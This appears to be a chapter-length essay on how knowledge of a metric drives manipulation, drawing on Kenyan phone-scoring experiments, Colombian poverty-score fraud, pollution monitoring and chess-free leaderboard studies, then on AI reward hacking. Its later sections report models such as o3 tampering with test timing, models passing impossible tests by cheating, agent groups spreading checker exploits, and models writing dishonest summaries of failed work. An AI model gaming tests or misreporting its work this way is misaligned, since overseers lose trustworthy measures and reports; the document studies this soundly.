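The earlier model of a shop buying links assumed that the shop knew what a link was worth. Suppose instead that it has to guess. If it cares only about its average profit, it buys

m = E[β]/c

links, where E[β] is the value it expects each link to have and c is its gaming cost. A shop that knows the true value β buys β/c links. A shop that thinks a link is as likely to hurt its ranking as to help it by the same amount expects nothing from links and buys none.

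Most agents are partly informed about the rule. If a shop believes that a link is worth β with probability q and −β otherwise, it buys (2q − 1)β/c links. At q = 75%, this is half as many as a fully informed shop would buy. The damage to the metric grows with the square of the number of links bought. In the earlier example, where half the shops could game and β was 2, the squared correlation between score and quality is 1 when q is 50%, 0.8 when q is 75% and 0.5 when every shop is certain. The metric is therefore damaged more when shops go from a good guess to certainty than when they go from ignorance to a good guess.

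To hold back manipulation, a secret formula has to leave agents unsure whether an action will raise or lower their score. If they are unsure only how much it will help, they may manipulate just as much. Unless it dislikes risk, a shop that thinks a link is equally likely to be worth nothing or £4 buys as many links as a shop that knows a link is worth £2. Secrecy often can't hide the direction of the effect, because anyone who knows that a search engine counts links can guess that links raise a page's ranking.

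Knowing *when* a metric applies has a different effect. Suppose a factory is inspected on one day in six and gains β for each unit of pollution it cuts that day. If it knows the date, it cuts β/c units on that day and nothing on the others. If the date is random, each day's cut has a one-in-six chance of counting, so it cuts β/(6c) units every day. The total over six days is the same, but the inspector records six times the average daily cut when the factory knows the date, and the true average when it doesn't.

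An agent that can repeatedly test a scoring rule may be able to learn it without being told. If a score is a weighted sum of ten features, and an agent can see its exact score after each attempt, it can change one feature at a time and work out all ten weights in eleven attempts. Real scores are noisier, so this usually takes longer. In 2015 Bloomberg reported that a swindler had spent several months studying an African phone lender's decisions, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. Once he had worked out how the lender's secret formula behaved, he took $30,000 from the lender in one day.

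### An experiment with phones

The best evidence on the value of knowing a formula comes from Kenya, where many people borrow small sums through phone apps that set loan sizes based on how applicants use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) reports an experiment that imitated these apps. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid people according to what an app inferred about them.

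The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app called Smart Sensing. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as how many calls they made, when they sent texts and how full they kept the battery. Every Wednesday it offered each participant a randomly chosen "challenge", and a week later the researchers sent the earnings to the participant's phone.

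In some weeks the app paid people a fixed amount whatever they did, which showed how they behaved when they had no reason to manipulate anything. In other weeks it paid for a single behaviour, for example 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent in the evening. The researchers varied the rate at random and sometimes made it negative, so that people lost money for each call or text. They could estimate how hard each behaviour was to manipulate from how much people changed it in response.

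| Behaviour | Gaming cost c, in cents per action squared | Extra actions a week for a reward of 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting a text from one more person | 6.04 | 0.17 |
| Adding a second to the average evening call | 19,761 | almost none |

The last column is 1/c, the response that the simple cost model predicts. The response was in fact roughly proportional to the reward, as the model assumes, although people reacted less to losing money than to earning it. These estimates are rough. A direct comparison put the effect of a 1-cent reward at 24.5 extra texts, with a standard error of 16. (The true value usually lies within two standard errors of an estimate.)

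People also found indirect ways to raise their payments. Paying them for missed incoming calls increased the number of texts they sent, perhaps because they were asking friends to ring them.

In the final weeks, each challenge paid participants according to a complete formula, which added up at most three behaviours, each with its own weight. The payment rose with the total. For example, the app might offer up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it predicted from a participant's phone use that they had a high income. Other challenges rewarded people for seeming intelligent, married or good with technology.

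The researchers decided at random whether to disclose the formula. People who did not see it knew that the app used their phone behaviour to estimate a target, such as income, but they had to guess which behaviours counted. The others read the formula in plain language, such as 5 shillings more for every 10 calls, and could move sliders to see how much a change in behaviour would earn them. Once someone had seen a formula for one target, the researchers never gave them a secret formula for the same target.

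### A formula that expects manipulation

The researchers also randomly chose which of two formulas to apply. The standard one used LASSO, a common form of regression that drops weak predictors. Its weights were those that best predicted a person's income or other characteristic from their behaviour in the weeks without rewards, on the assumption that this behaviour would stay the same afterwards.

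The other formula allowed for the manipulation it would cause, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's method. They had assumed that the costs of manipulation were known, but Björkegren and colleagues measured them. Let y be the payment a person ought to receive and x_k how much of behaviour k the person would naturally do. Under a formula with weights β_k, the person does

x_k + g·β_k/c_k

where c_k is the cost of manipulating that behaviour and g is the person's gaming ability. The researchers looked for the constant α and the weights that minimised the average of

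[y − α − Σ β_k·(x_k + g·β_k/c_k)]²

over everyone in the training data.

The researchers estimated x_k from the weeks without rewards and c_k from the weeks that rewarded one behaviour. To estimate how much gaming ability, g, varied, they compared each person's response with the model's prediction, then shrank the difference because part of it was chance variation from week to week. Nobody knows an applicant's gaming ability when the formula is in use, so for each person they drew ten values of g at random from the estimated range and averaged the results. They limited both kinds of formula to three behaviours, partly so that people could read them on a small screen.

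As in the earlier models, adjusting the constant would be enough if everyone had the same g, but g varies from person to person, so the weights have to shrink. Frankel and Kartik call shrinking the weights "flattening" the rule.

The standard formula for income added 0.63 cents per call made and 0.07 cents per text received, and subtracted 0.40 cents per text sent. The robust formula lowered the reward for calls only slightly, to 0.54 cents. It cut the penalty for sending a text to 0.11 cents, dropped incoming texts, and added a penalty of 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening. A behaviour's contribution to manipulated payments is proportional to β²/c, so the smaller penalty for sending a text reduces the distortion from sending fewer texts by a factor of about 14.

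When the final phase began, the researchers had no data on how people would respond to complete formulas, so they used their judgement to choose an amount of shrinkage that made the robust formulas noticeably different from the standard ones. They checked this choice against results as they came in and kept it in all but one week. In a later analysis, a version of the model that left out unexplained differences in gaming ability did no better than assuming no manipulation at ranking the disclosed formulas by accuracy. The differences between people therefore seem to matter more than the average response, as the theory suggests.

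### The effect of disclosure

Each payment's error is the difference between what the person received and what they should have received, given their actual income or other characteristic. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) across all the targets.

| Formula | Secret | Disclosed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 | 23% |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 | 11% |

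Björkegren and colleagues estimate the loss from disclosure at 23% for the standard formula (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and 9.3% for the robust one (standard error 4.2 points). The 9.3% compares the disclosed robust formula with the secret standard one, because a decision-maker who adopted the robust formula and disclosed it at the same time would be making that change. Compared with its own secret version, the robust formula lost 11%. The two formulas performed about equally well when both were secret, but when both were disclosed, the robust one's error was 51 cents lower, a difference unlikely to arise by chance.

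People's behaviour changed as the theory predicts. About 75% of the estimated changes were in the direction the formula rewarded when people could see it, compared with only 38.5% when it was secret. People who couldn't see the formula were guessing, and often guessed wrong. In the income challenge, for instance, they seem to have sent more texts and made fewer calls, the opposite of what the formula rewarded, though this could have been chance.

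But they did not move as far as the model predicted. From the measured costs, the model forecast that disclosing the standard formulas would raise their error to about $7.80, more than double the error without manipulation, but the actual error was $4.64. The forecast for the robust formulas, $4.03, was much closer to the actual $4.13. Participants had only a week with each formula and several behaviours to consider at once, and the payments were capped, so many of them may have stopped well short of their best response. The robust method works by avoiding formulas that would be easy to exploit, and it evidently does not need an exact forecast of manipulation to do this.

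The 23% may overstate how much an average formula loses when disclosed. The researchers preferred targets for which the standard and robust formulas differed, and they acknowledge that this probably favoured formulas that were unusually easy to manipulate. The effect also varied between targets. For income alone, disclosure raised the standard formula's error by only 13 cents, too little to distinguish from chance with about 80 observations in each group.

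Another problem is that many participants had earlier been paid for one of the behaviours in the formula they later faced, so they had practised manipulating it. An analysis in the online appendix excludes them. The robust formula still did better than the standard one when both were disclosed, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68. But the standard formula's error was now higher when it was secret, at $5.12, than when it was disclosed. The $5.12 figure has a standard error of 45 cents, so this reversal may be due to chance. The robust formula's advantage under disclosure therefore doesn't depend on participants who had practice, but the evidence that disclosure did harm partly does.

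A cruder method may be enough for some purposes. The researchers used their model to simulate a standard formula for income that excluded the half of the behaviours that were easiest to manipulate. Its predicted error when disclosed was $3.60, compared with $3.59 for the robust formula and $3.88 for an unrestricted standard one. They also asked 171 people, including 13 experts, to guess how Kenyans would respond to various rewards. One respondent described phoning a friend and leaving the line open all day. The guesses were only loosely related to the measured difficulty of manipulating each behaviour, with a correlation of 0.30, but a robust formula based on them still had a predicted error of $3.64 for income. For intelligence, none of these methods made much difference.

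### Colombia's poverty score

The Kenyan participants could earn at most $10 in a week. In Colombia, local officials with elections to win learned the formula that determined who received subsidised health insurance.

In the 1990s the Colombian government began a Census of the Poor that scored each family from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns and cities, families that scored 47 or less could get subsidized health insurance. Officials visited homes and asked about schooling, income, housing and water supply, and a computer program from the central government turned the answers into a score. Each municipality arranged its own interviews and entered its own data. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied how the scores changed between 1994 and 2003, using records for about 18 million people.

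At first many people believed that anyone interviewed would qualify. Local politicians could therefore please voters by interviewing more of them, and the number of interviews jumped before the 1997 mayoral elections. This was legal, and the distribution of scores had no break at 47.

Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, noticeably more families scored at or just below 47 than just above it, and the gap widened over the following years.

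An official who had the formula could see which answers to change. In Camacho and Conover's appendix, a cement floor adds 3.6967 points and a dirt floor adds none. If somebody recorded a cement floor as dirt, a family with a score of 49 would drop to 45.3 and qualify. Most of the manipulation seems to have worked this way, because when the researchers recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, the results usually matched the entered scores and still bunched at 47. A few municipalities instead entered scores that the formula could not produce.

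The researchers also searched for families in the same municipality and month whose answers were almost identical, and found about 415,000 people with such records. Officials had interviewed 91% of them after 1997, and 97% had scores below the cutoff, compared with about half of the people in an earlier national survey. One municipality reported interviewing some 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day and gave all of them a score of 31.

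The gap at 47 was larger where elections were close and an extra vote therefore mattered more. Camacho and Conover measured competition by the winner's margin in the previous election. When competition rose by one standard deviation, the gap in the six months before the next election rose by 0.18 standard deviations. This relationship did not appear in other months, which suggests that the timing had to do with votes. Cheating was also very slightly less common where more community organisations or newspaper readers could notice it.

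From a rough comparison of the census with household surveys, the researchers estimate that about three million people in total had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. We cannot tell from this estimate how many of them were undeserving, because a formula based on floors and water pipes will misjudge some families who really are poor.

The evidence that somebody aimed for scores just below 47 is very strong. A recession in 1999 made many Colombians poorer, but it could not have pushed their scores to one side of 47 in particular, and three household surveys showed no gap there. The researchers also found that the pattern was not explained by the formula itself or by whether officials had begun to visit poorer neighbourhoods.

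It is harder to be sure that the pamphlet caused the growth in manipulation in Colombia. In Kenya, the researchers chose at random who saw a formula, so the people who did not see it showed what would have happened otherwise. In Colombia, the government informed officials across the country at about the same time, so there is no comparable group without the formula, and the exact date is uncertain. Voters were also learning in these years that they needed a low score, which would have given politicians more reason to lower scores even without the pamphlet. What voters learned and what officials learned probably reinforced each other, and their effects cannot be separated with these data.

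### Predictable questions and word lists

Agents can learn a lot about a metric without seeing its formula, if it keeps measuring the same things. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required American states to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year. Each state had an official list of "standards", the skills it expected pupils to learn. In *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era*, Jennings and Bearak (2014) compared these lists with the questions that three states asked. A few standards accounted for a large share of the marks, and the tests left others out year after year.

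Pupils did better on questions about skills that had carried more marks in earlier years. We would expect this if teachers had studied past tests and concentrated on what came up, as in the earlier example of a test that always draws on the same 40 topics. The result is not conclusive, because a skill that appears in every test may be one that teachers would stress anyway. The study is still useful because it looks at individual questions, whereas comparing two whole tests can show that scores are inflated but not which skills teachers had learned to expect.

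With company reports, it is clearer when the rule became public. Many investors use software to read these reports, and one simple way to judge their tone is to count negative words. Researchers used to rely on a general list of negative words from Harvard, which included "tax", "cost" and "liability" even though such words are routine in accounts. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list designed for finance, which became widely used.

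Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang (2023) asked whether companies had changed their wording in response. They estimated how many machine readers a company could expect from how often software had downloaded its earlier reports. After 2011, companies with more machine readers began to avoid words on the new list more than words on the Harvard list.

The comparison between the lists matters because a company that has a good year will use fewer negative words of every kind, but has no obvious reason to drop only those that Loughran and McDonald chose. The effect was also stronger among companies that needed to raise money. These companies were not a random group, and some might have adopted a new style in 2011 for other reasons, but that style would be very unlikely to match the list by chance.

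When a company replaces a listed word with a milder one, the facts in its report stay the same, so a careful human reader may lose no information. But the software's score becomes less informative, and investors who keep using the old list will judge some companies too favourably.

### Knowing the day

Under the Clean Air Act, many American air monitoring stations measured fine particles only once every six days, because somebody had to collect a filter and weigh it in a laboratory. The government published the dates in advance. Eric Zou (2021) used satellite images to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days at these sites.

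Because monitoring follows a six-day cycle, each day of the week is monitored once every 42 days, so lighter Sunday traffic cannot explain a difference between monitored and unmonitored days. The weather has no six-day cycle that could explain one either. Zou found about 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days. The gap was larger when a city was in danger of breaking the federal limit. Cities were also more likely on monitored days to issue air-quality warnings, which ask people and businesses to pollute less.

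A gap of 1.6% is small, but the satellite measures all the particles in the air, including dust and smoke from elsewhere that nobody in the city can control. The local response must have been larger as a share of the pollution people could cut. Some of it may have been well meant. An official who can issue only a few warnings a year before people start ignoring them has a reason to save them for dirty days, but no health reason to prefer monitored days.

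The foreign banks that withdrew about a tenth of the money in an American repo market at the end of each quarter responded much more strongly to a known date, probably because they could adjust more easily. A bank can let a short loan expire and renew it a few days later, whereas a factory has to interrupt production and a city has to persuade thousands of drivers.

### Private trials

AI developers have been able to test their products against a metric before the result counted. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes. A high rank brought valuable publicity, and in 2025 developers and journalists often treated the ranking as a measure of which model was best.

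*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that a few large companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model, see how each scored, and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

Testing several versions and reporting only the best score can raise a company's result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose chance moves each version's score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. A company that tests one version can expect an average score, but the expected best of two is about 6 points above average, the best of ten about 15 and the best of 27 about 20. Most of the benefit comes from the first few attempts. To check that luck matters in practice, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, and the copies' scores differed by 17 points.

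The versions usually differ, so a company's choice among them partly reflects a real difference. But that difference may be in traits that voters reward rather than in how well the model answers. In April 2025 Meta advertised the second-place Arena score of a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download came about 32nd when the Arena tested it.

Taking part also gives a company data on what Arena visitors ask and which answers they prefer. In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers trained a model with different shares of Arena data. It won 23.5% of comparisons on a test built from Arena questions when trained with no Arena data, and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mix. It did no better on a general knowledge test, so it had become better at producing answers this audience prefers without becoming more knowledgeable.

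The Arena's operators disputed parts of the paper. They said they had openly allowed testing before release, and that choosing the best version gave a much smaller advantage than the researchers claimed because new votes continue to arrive after a model is published. Those votes correct for luck, but they cannot correct for a model fitted to the voters' tastes, since the new voters have the same tastes as the old ones.

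These models are long out of date, but the method is not specific to them. CORE, which rewrote product descriptions for AI assistants, also worked by trial and error and needed only the rankings.

### Why there is no common growth rate

The results so far do not give a single number for how much manipulation increases when agents learn a rule.

| Case | What agents knew or could do | Measured result |
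|---|---|---|
| Kenyan phones, standard formula | Read the formula | Prediction error 23% higher |
| Kenyan phones, robust formula | Read the formula | Prediction error 11% higher than when secret |
| Colombian poverty scores | Read the formula | New gap at 47; about 3 million scores changed |
| American state tests | Predict the skills tested | Better results on those skills |
| Company reports | Read the word list | Fewer listed words, relative to an older list |
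| Air pollution | Know the day | 1.6% less on monitored days |
| Bank borrowing | Know the day | About a tenth of the market withdrawn |
| Chatbot Arena | Train on the Arena's data | Wins up from 23.5% to 49.9% |

The last column mixes different quantities. An increase in prediction error measures damage to the metric, while a fall in borrowing measures a change in the agents' behaviour. One can be large when the other is small. If every Kenyan had made ten extra calls, behaviour would have changed a great deal, but lowering the constant would have corrected the payments. Colombia initially had no gap at 47, so the gap's growth can't be expressed as a percentage.

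Even with a common unit, the effect of disclosure would depend on what agents had already guessed. In the simple model, telling a shop the true value of a link multiplies its purchases by 1/(2q − 1), where q is how sure it already was that links help. A shop that was 95% sure buys 11% more, one that was 75% sure buys twice as many, and one that had no idea (q = 50%) goes from none to the full amount. A search engine would probably change very little by announcing that links count, whereas the Kenyan participants often moved in the wrong direction until they saw the formula.

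The stakes and the time also differed. People in Nairobi had a week to exploit each formula for a few dollars, with nobody to teach them. Colombian officials had years, could copy what worked in the next town, and were competing for public office. The gap at 47 kept widening long after officials received the pamphlet, so a week-long experiment may measure only the start of the response.

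## Do more capable agents manipulate more?

In Nairobi, some people changed their behaviour much more than others for the same reward. In the earlier model such people have lower gaming costs, so we might expect skilled agents to manipulate more. But skill can also make honest work easier, and some skilled agents have no wish to cheat. It helps to split the chance that an agent games a metric into three parts:

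P(games) = P(has an opportunity) × P(finds a way, given an opportunity) × P(uses it, having found it)

P(finds a way) measures the agent's ability, and P(uses it) measures its inclination. Suppose every task contains a loophole. An older AI model finds it 20% of the time and then uses it in 90% of those cases, so it games 18% of tasks. A newer model finds the loophole 90% of the time but uses it in only 10% of those cases, so it games 9%. The newer model is far better at finding loopholes but games half as many tasks. If it had kept the older model's inclination, it would have gamed 81%.

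Most studies measure only the product of the three, so they can show that gaming rose or fell without showing why.

### Fish sellers learn from inspections

Some of the clearest evidence on how people get better at gaming a system comes from Chile, which bans the sale of Pacific hake every September while the fish reproduce. For *Slippery Fish* (2022), Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak worked with the national fisheries service to inspect street markets during the 2015 ban. They randomly chose which of 106 groups of vendors to inspect. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

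The service wanted vendors to stop selling hake, but it could count only the hake its inspectors found. To measure the sales that inspectors missed, the researchers sent mystery shoppers to ask for hake even when none was on display.

The shoppers found that some vendors hid hake in a cooler behind the price board, while others put fresh hake on ice and claimed it was frozen fish from August, before the ban. The law forbade frozen hake too, but inspectors tended to allow it. Many vendors admitted to the shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" hake.

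Both tricks were rare at the start of the month, but by the end nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas used one of them. After a fourth inspection, almost all of them did. In uninspected markets, shoppers found about 4% of vendors using the tricks within 10 kilometres of an inspected market and none farther away, so the tricks probably spread by word of mouth.

The inspections cut the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by 18 percentage points. When the researchers also counted hidden and frozen hake, the estimated drop was 13 points, which could be due to chance.

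Their model shows how practice can turn an honest vendor into a dishonest one. Let v be the profit from selling hake, Ω the fine, θ the chance of an inspection, g the chance that a trick fools the inspector and c the cost of the trick. On average, a vendor earns

v − Ωθ from selling openly

v − Ωθ(1 − g) − c from selling with the trick

With a profit of $40, a 30% chance of inspection and the $200 fine, selling openly loses $20 on average. A beginner who uses a $5 trick that works 20% of the time would still lose $13 on average, so she obeys the ban. If she improves until the trick works 60% of the time and nothing else changes, she would make $11 on average, so she starts selling again.

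Each inspection makes vendors expect more inspections, but it also teaches them what inspectors overlook. This could explain why two visits a week reduced hake sales by only 7 percentage points while one visit a week reduced them by 16, though that gap could easily be chance (p = 0.28). The difference between schedules was clearer, with inspections on a fixed schedule reducing sales by 6 points and those on an irregular one by 19 (p = 0.036). Vendors who knew the schedule could sell at another market or on another day, so this result reflects opportunity as well as skill.

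People can keep learning for much longer than a month. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite a 2008 study by Banerjee and colleagues of a scheme that punished absent nurses. The scheme worked at first, but within 18 months health officials had completely undermined it.

These studies are about practice with a particular metric. They don't compare clever vendors with less clever ones, so they provide little evidence about general ability, which is what people usually mean when they call an AI system more capable.

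### Predictions of a threshold

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, predicts that as optimisation becomes more powerful, regressional Goodhart effects appear first, followed roughly in order by causal, extremal and adversarial ones. It argues that adversarial effects are hard to see early because an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over, and because an adversary that arises from a system's own search will not appear until the search is powerful enough to produce one.

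The second reason applies only when the search has to create the adversary. Chilean fish sellers already existed and wanted to sell hake, and putting a fish on ice takes very little optimisation. The prediction is therefore a poor guide to gaming by people, but it may still be right about machine learning.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied language models that are now long out of date. Developers often train such models with a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers let a large reward model stand in for human opinion, which was the goal, and used smaller ones as the metric. They generated n answers to each question, picked the one with the best metric score, and found that the goal score followed

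R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's usual answers, and α and β depend on the quality of the metric. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the goal score is 0.83 for the best of 10 answers, peaks at 1 for the best of about 150, and falls to 0.66 for the best of 60,000.

Searching harder damaged the goal, but using a larger model to write the answers did not make the damage worse. The gap between metric and goal was almost the same for a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) as for one with 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects, because they thought their models were too weak to carry out adversarial strategies. They warned that their formulas might fail for stronger models.

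Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that more capable agents could do more harm. They trained small agents in four simulated worlds, using nine rewards they had deliberately made slightly wrong. They defined optimisation power as the range of strategies an agent can effectively search. They varied it mainly through model size, but also through training time and the precision of the agent's actions and observations.

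In one simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The goal was short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller models learned to join the traffic, but larger ones learned to stop on the slip road, which can raise the average. For example, if 20 cars slow to 50 miles an hour to let in a car doing 40, the average is 49.5. If the joining car stops instead, the others can do 60 and the average rises to 57.1, although the stopped car never finishes its journey.

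Training on five of the nine rewards produced agents that did badly on the goal, and with four of those five, performance on the goal dropped abruptly as models grew. The other four rewards caused no such harm. In a flying game that rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger agents flew better and also scored more points, which was the goal.

An abrupt change like this could come from steady improvement in the agent's ability at each step of a trick, if we see only whether the whole trick worked. Suppose a trick takes ten steps. An agent that gets each step right half the time will succeed in about 0.1% of attempts. At 90% a step it will succeed in about 35% of attempts, and at 99% a step, in about 90%.

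### Models that exploit their tests

By 2025, language models were using tricks that required some understanding of how people scored them. The nonprofit evaluator METR gave OpenAI's o3 various programming tasks and looked for "reward hacking", the usual term in AI research for gaming a score. One task was to write a fast program, which METR's software timed and whose output it compared with a correct answer. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 wrote a program that found the answer the software had already worked out, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed to run almost instantly.

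METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was about 30%, and on one task it happened in every run. METR suggests the difference may be because the model could read all the scoring code on RE-Bench. But RE-Bench tasks were also harder, which made honest success less likely.

METR also paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. Skilled programmers could probably have found many of the same tricks, which suggests that people and models differ more in inclination than in ability. The comparison is imperfect because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

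On one task, asking o3 not to cheat clearly did not help much. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reprints the results from METR. With the original instructions, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 attempts. When METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, the figure was 95%. The increase could be due to chance.

A model that cheats on a hard task may do so only because it cannot find an honest solution. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made honest success impossible for every model. They took programming problems with automatic tests and changed the tests to contradict the instructions. For example, a program that should return 2 would pass only if it returned 3. They told models to follow the written instructions and not to alter the tests, so any model whose program passed had cheated.

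OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of a set of impossible tasks based on faults in real software, but on only 2.9% of a similar set based on short, self-contained problems. On the software tasks, models that did better on the original, possible versions generally cheated more. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Stronger models may appear to cheat more partly because Zhong and colleagues counted only successful cheats. Greater ability would therefore raise the measured cheating rate even if the inclination to cheat stayed the same. In a related result, *Countdown-Code* (2026) found lower rates of reward hacking on harder programming problems, probably because the hacks were harder to carry out.

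The instructions also mattered. On one set of short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loosely worded instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop and explain if a test was faulty. Since the model's ability was the same in both cases, a gap of 20 or 30 percentage points between two models is weak evidence about capability unless both had the same instructions. Even then, different instructions might reverse the gap.

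### How one agent's trick spreads

AI agents increasingly work in groups and can read each other's work, so one that finds a loophole can pass it to the rest. If each agent has an independent chance p of finding it, the chance that at least one of N agents does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each agent independently has a 1% chance of finding a trick, the chance that at least one finds it is 63% for 100 agents and 92% for 256. A group can therefore have access to a trick that a typical member would almost never find, as the Chilean vendors did when they copied each other. How much the group then cheats depends on whether the others are willing to use the trick.

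Researchers at Google DeepMind watched cheating spread through a group of 100 agents trying to prove mathematical results. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had honestly solved 37 problems when one found a way to get false proofs past the automatic checker. The method spread through a shared library, and the group cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, for example by checking the false proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

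Such incidents do not show how much agents influence one another, because the agents that find a trick may already have been looking for one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this problem about another group of agents, which shared exploits on a message board. Those agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already exploring how to cheat.

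An experiment can avoid the problem by controlling what each agent sees. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each a separate session of an AI model. The agents received impossible problems from ImpossibleBench and a rule against writing code to fit particular tests. They could obey the rule by submitting correct code that failed the problem's faulty test, or by giving up and explaining why.

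Most of the experiments used a model called GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' code. Software labelled this code "accepted" if it passed the tests. The cheating rate was 4% among agents whose record contained only honest work and 94% among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

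| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Luna's 44% is far above its rates of 4% and 7% elsewhere, probably because one sentence in the team instructions explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and did not get the sentence.

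The sentence did not teach the agents a trick, so it must have changed their inclination to cheat. An accepted cheat in the record could change both inclination and ability, because it supplies working code and shows that cheating is rewarded. Vaid separated the two effects by keeping the code the same and adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. This lowered copying from 96% to 68%, but most agents still copied code that had led to a penalty. Showing the trick to lone agents as an anonymous piece of code had a much smaller effect, raising cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

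The habit often did not last. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheat and no labels, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

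Seeing an accepted cheat did not lead Claude Opus 5.5 to copy it, and the model reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw one. However, Vaid cites a 2026 experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Susceptibility seems to depend on the model and the setting, and neither experiment shows that it rises or falls with capability.

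### Newer models that cheat less

Several recent models, including Opus 5.5, are more capable than their predecessors and cheat less in tests. Developers publish many of these results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. In April 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on impossible tasks and compared it with the less capable Claude Opus 4.6. The web page *Reward Hacking* gives these cheating rates from the system card.

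| Impossible task | Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | No warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming | Warning against cheating | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using on-screen menus and buttons | No warning | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using on-screen menus and buttons | Warning against cheating | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every row. Some of these figures are probably noisy, since they show Opus 4.6 cheating more on the menu tasks when warned, which would be odd if the effect were real. Such tests may also miss some forms of cheating, such as silently reinterpreting a problem or making up input data, both of which the summary mentions.

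Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, includes a test in which a model had to summarise a programming session where tests had failed and features were missing. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that analysed the card, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 scored 6.0%, although Anthropic describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5. Small differences in these rates can therefore arise without any difference in capability.

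Companies have an interest in reporting progress, but outside tests also found low rates in some capable models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of tasks and never used an exploit, while the older GPT-4o completed 79.5% and used one in 0.9% of cases. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend over time across all models, but it did find a downward trend among Anthropic's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

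There are at least three possible reasons for a fall. The most innocent is that better models have less need to cheat. *SpecBench* (2026) gave models long programming projects with some visible tests and some hidden ones. It measured the gap between the two scores, as researchers do when they give pupils an unfamiliar exam. Weak and strong models did almost equally well on the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so their gap was smaller, though even the strongest still had one. A gap can come from poor work as well as from gaming, since a weak programmer may honestly write code that fails in unfamiliar cases.

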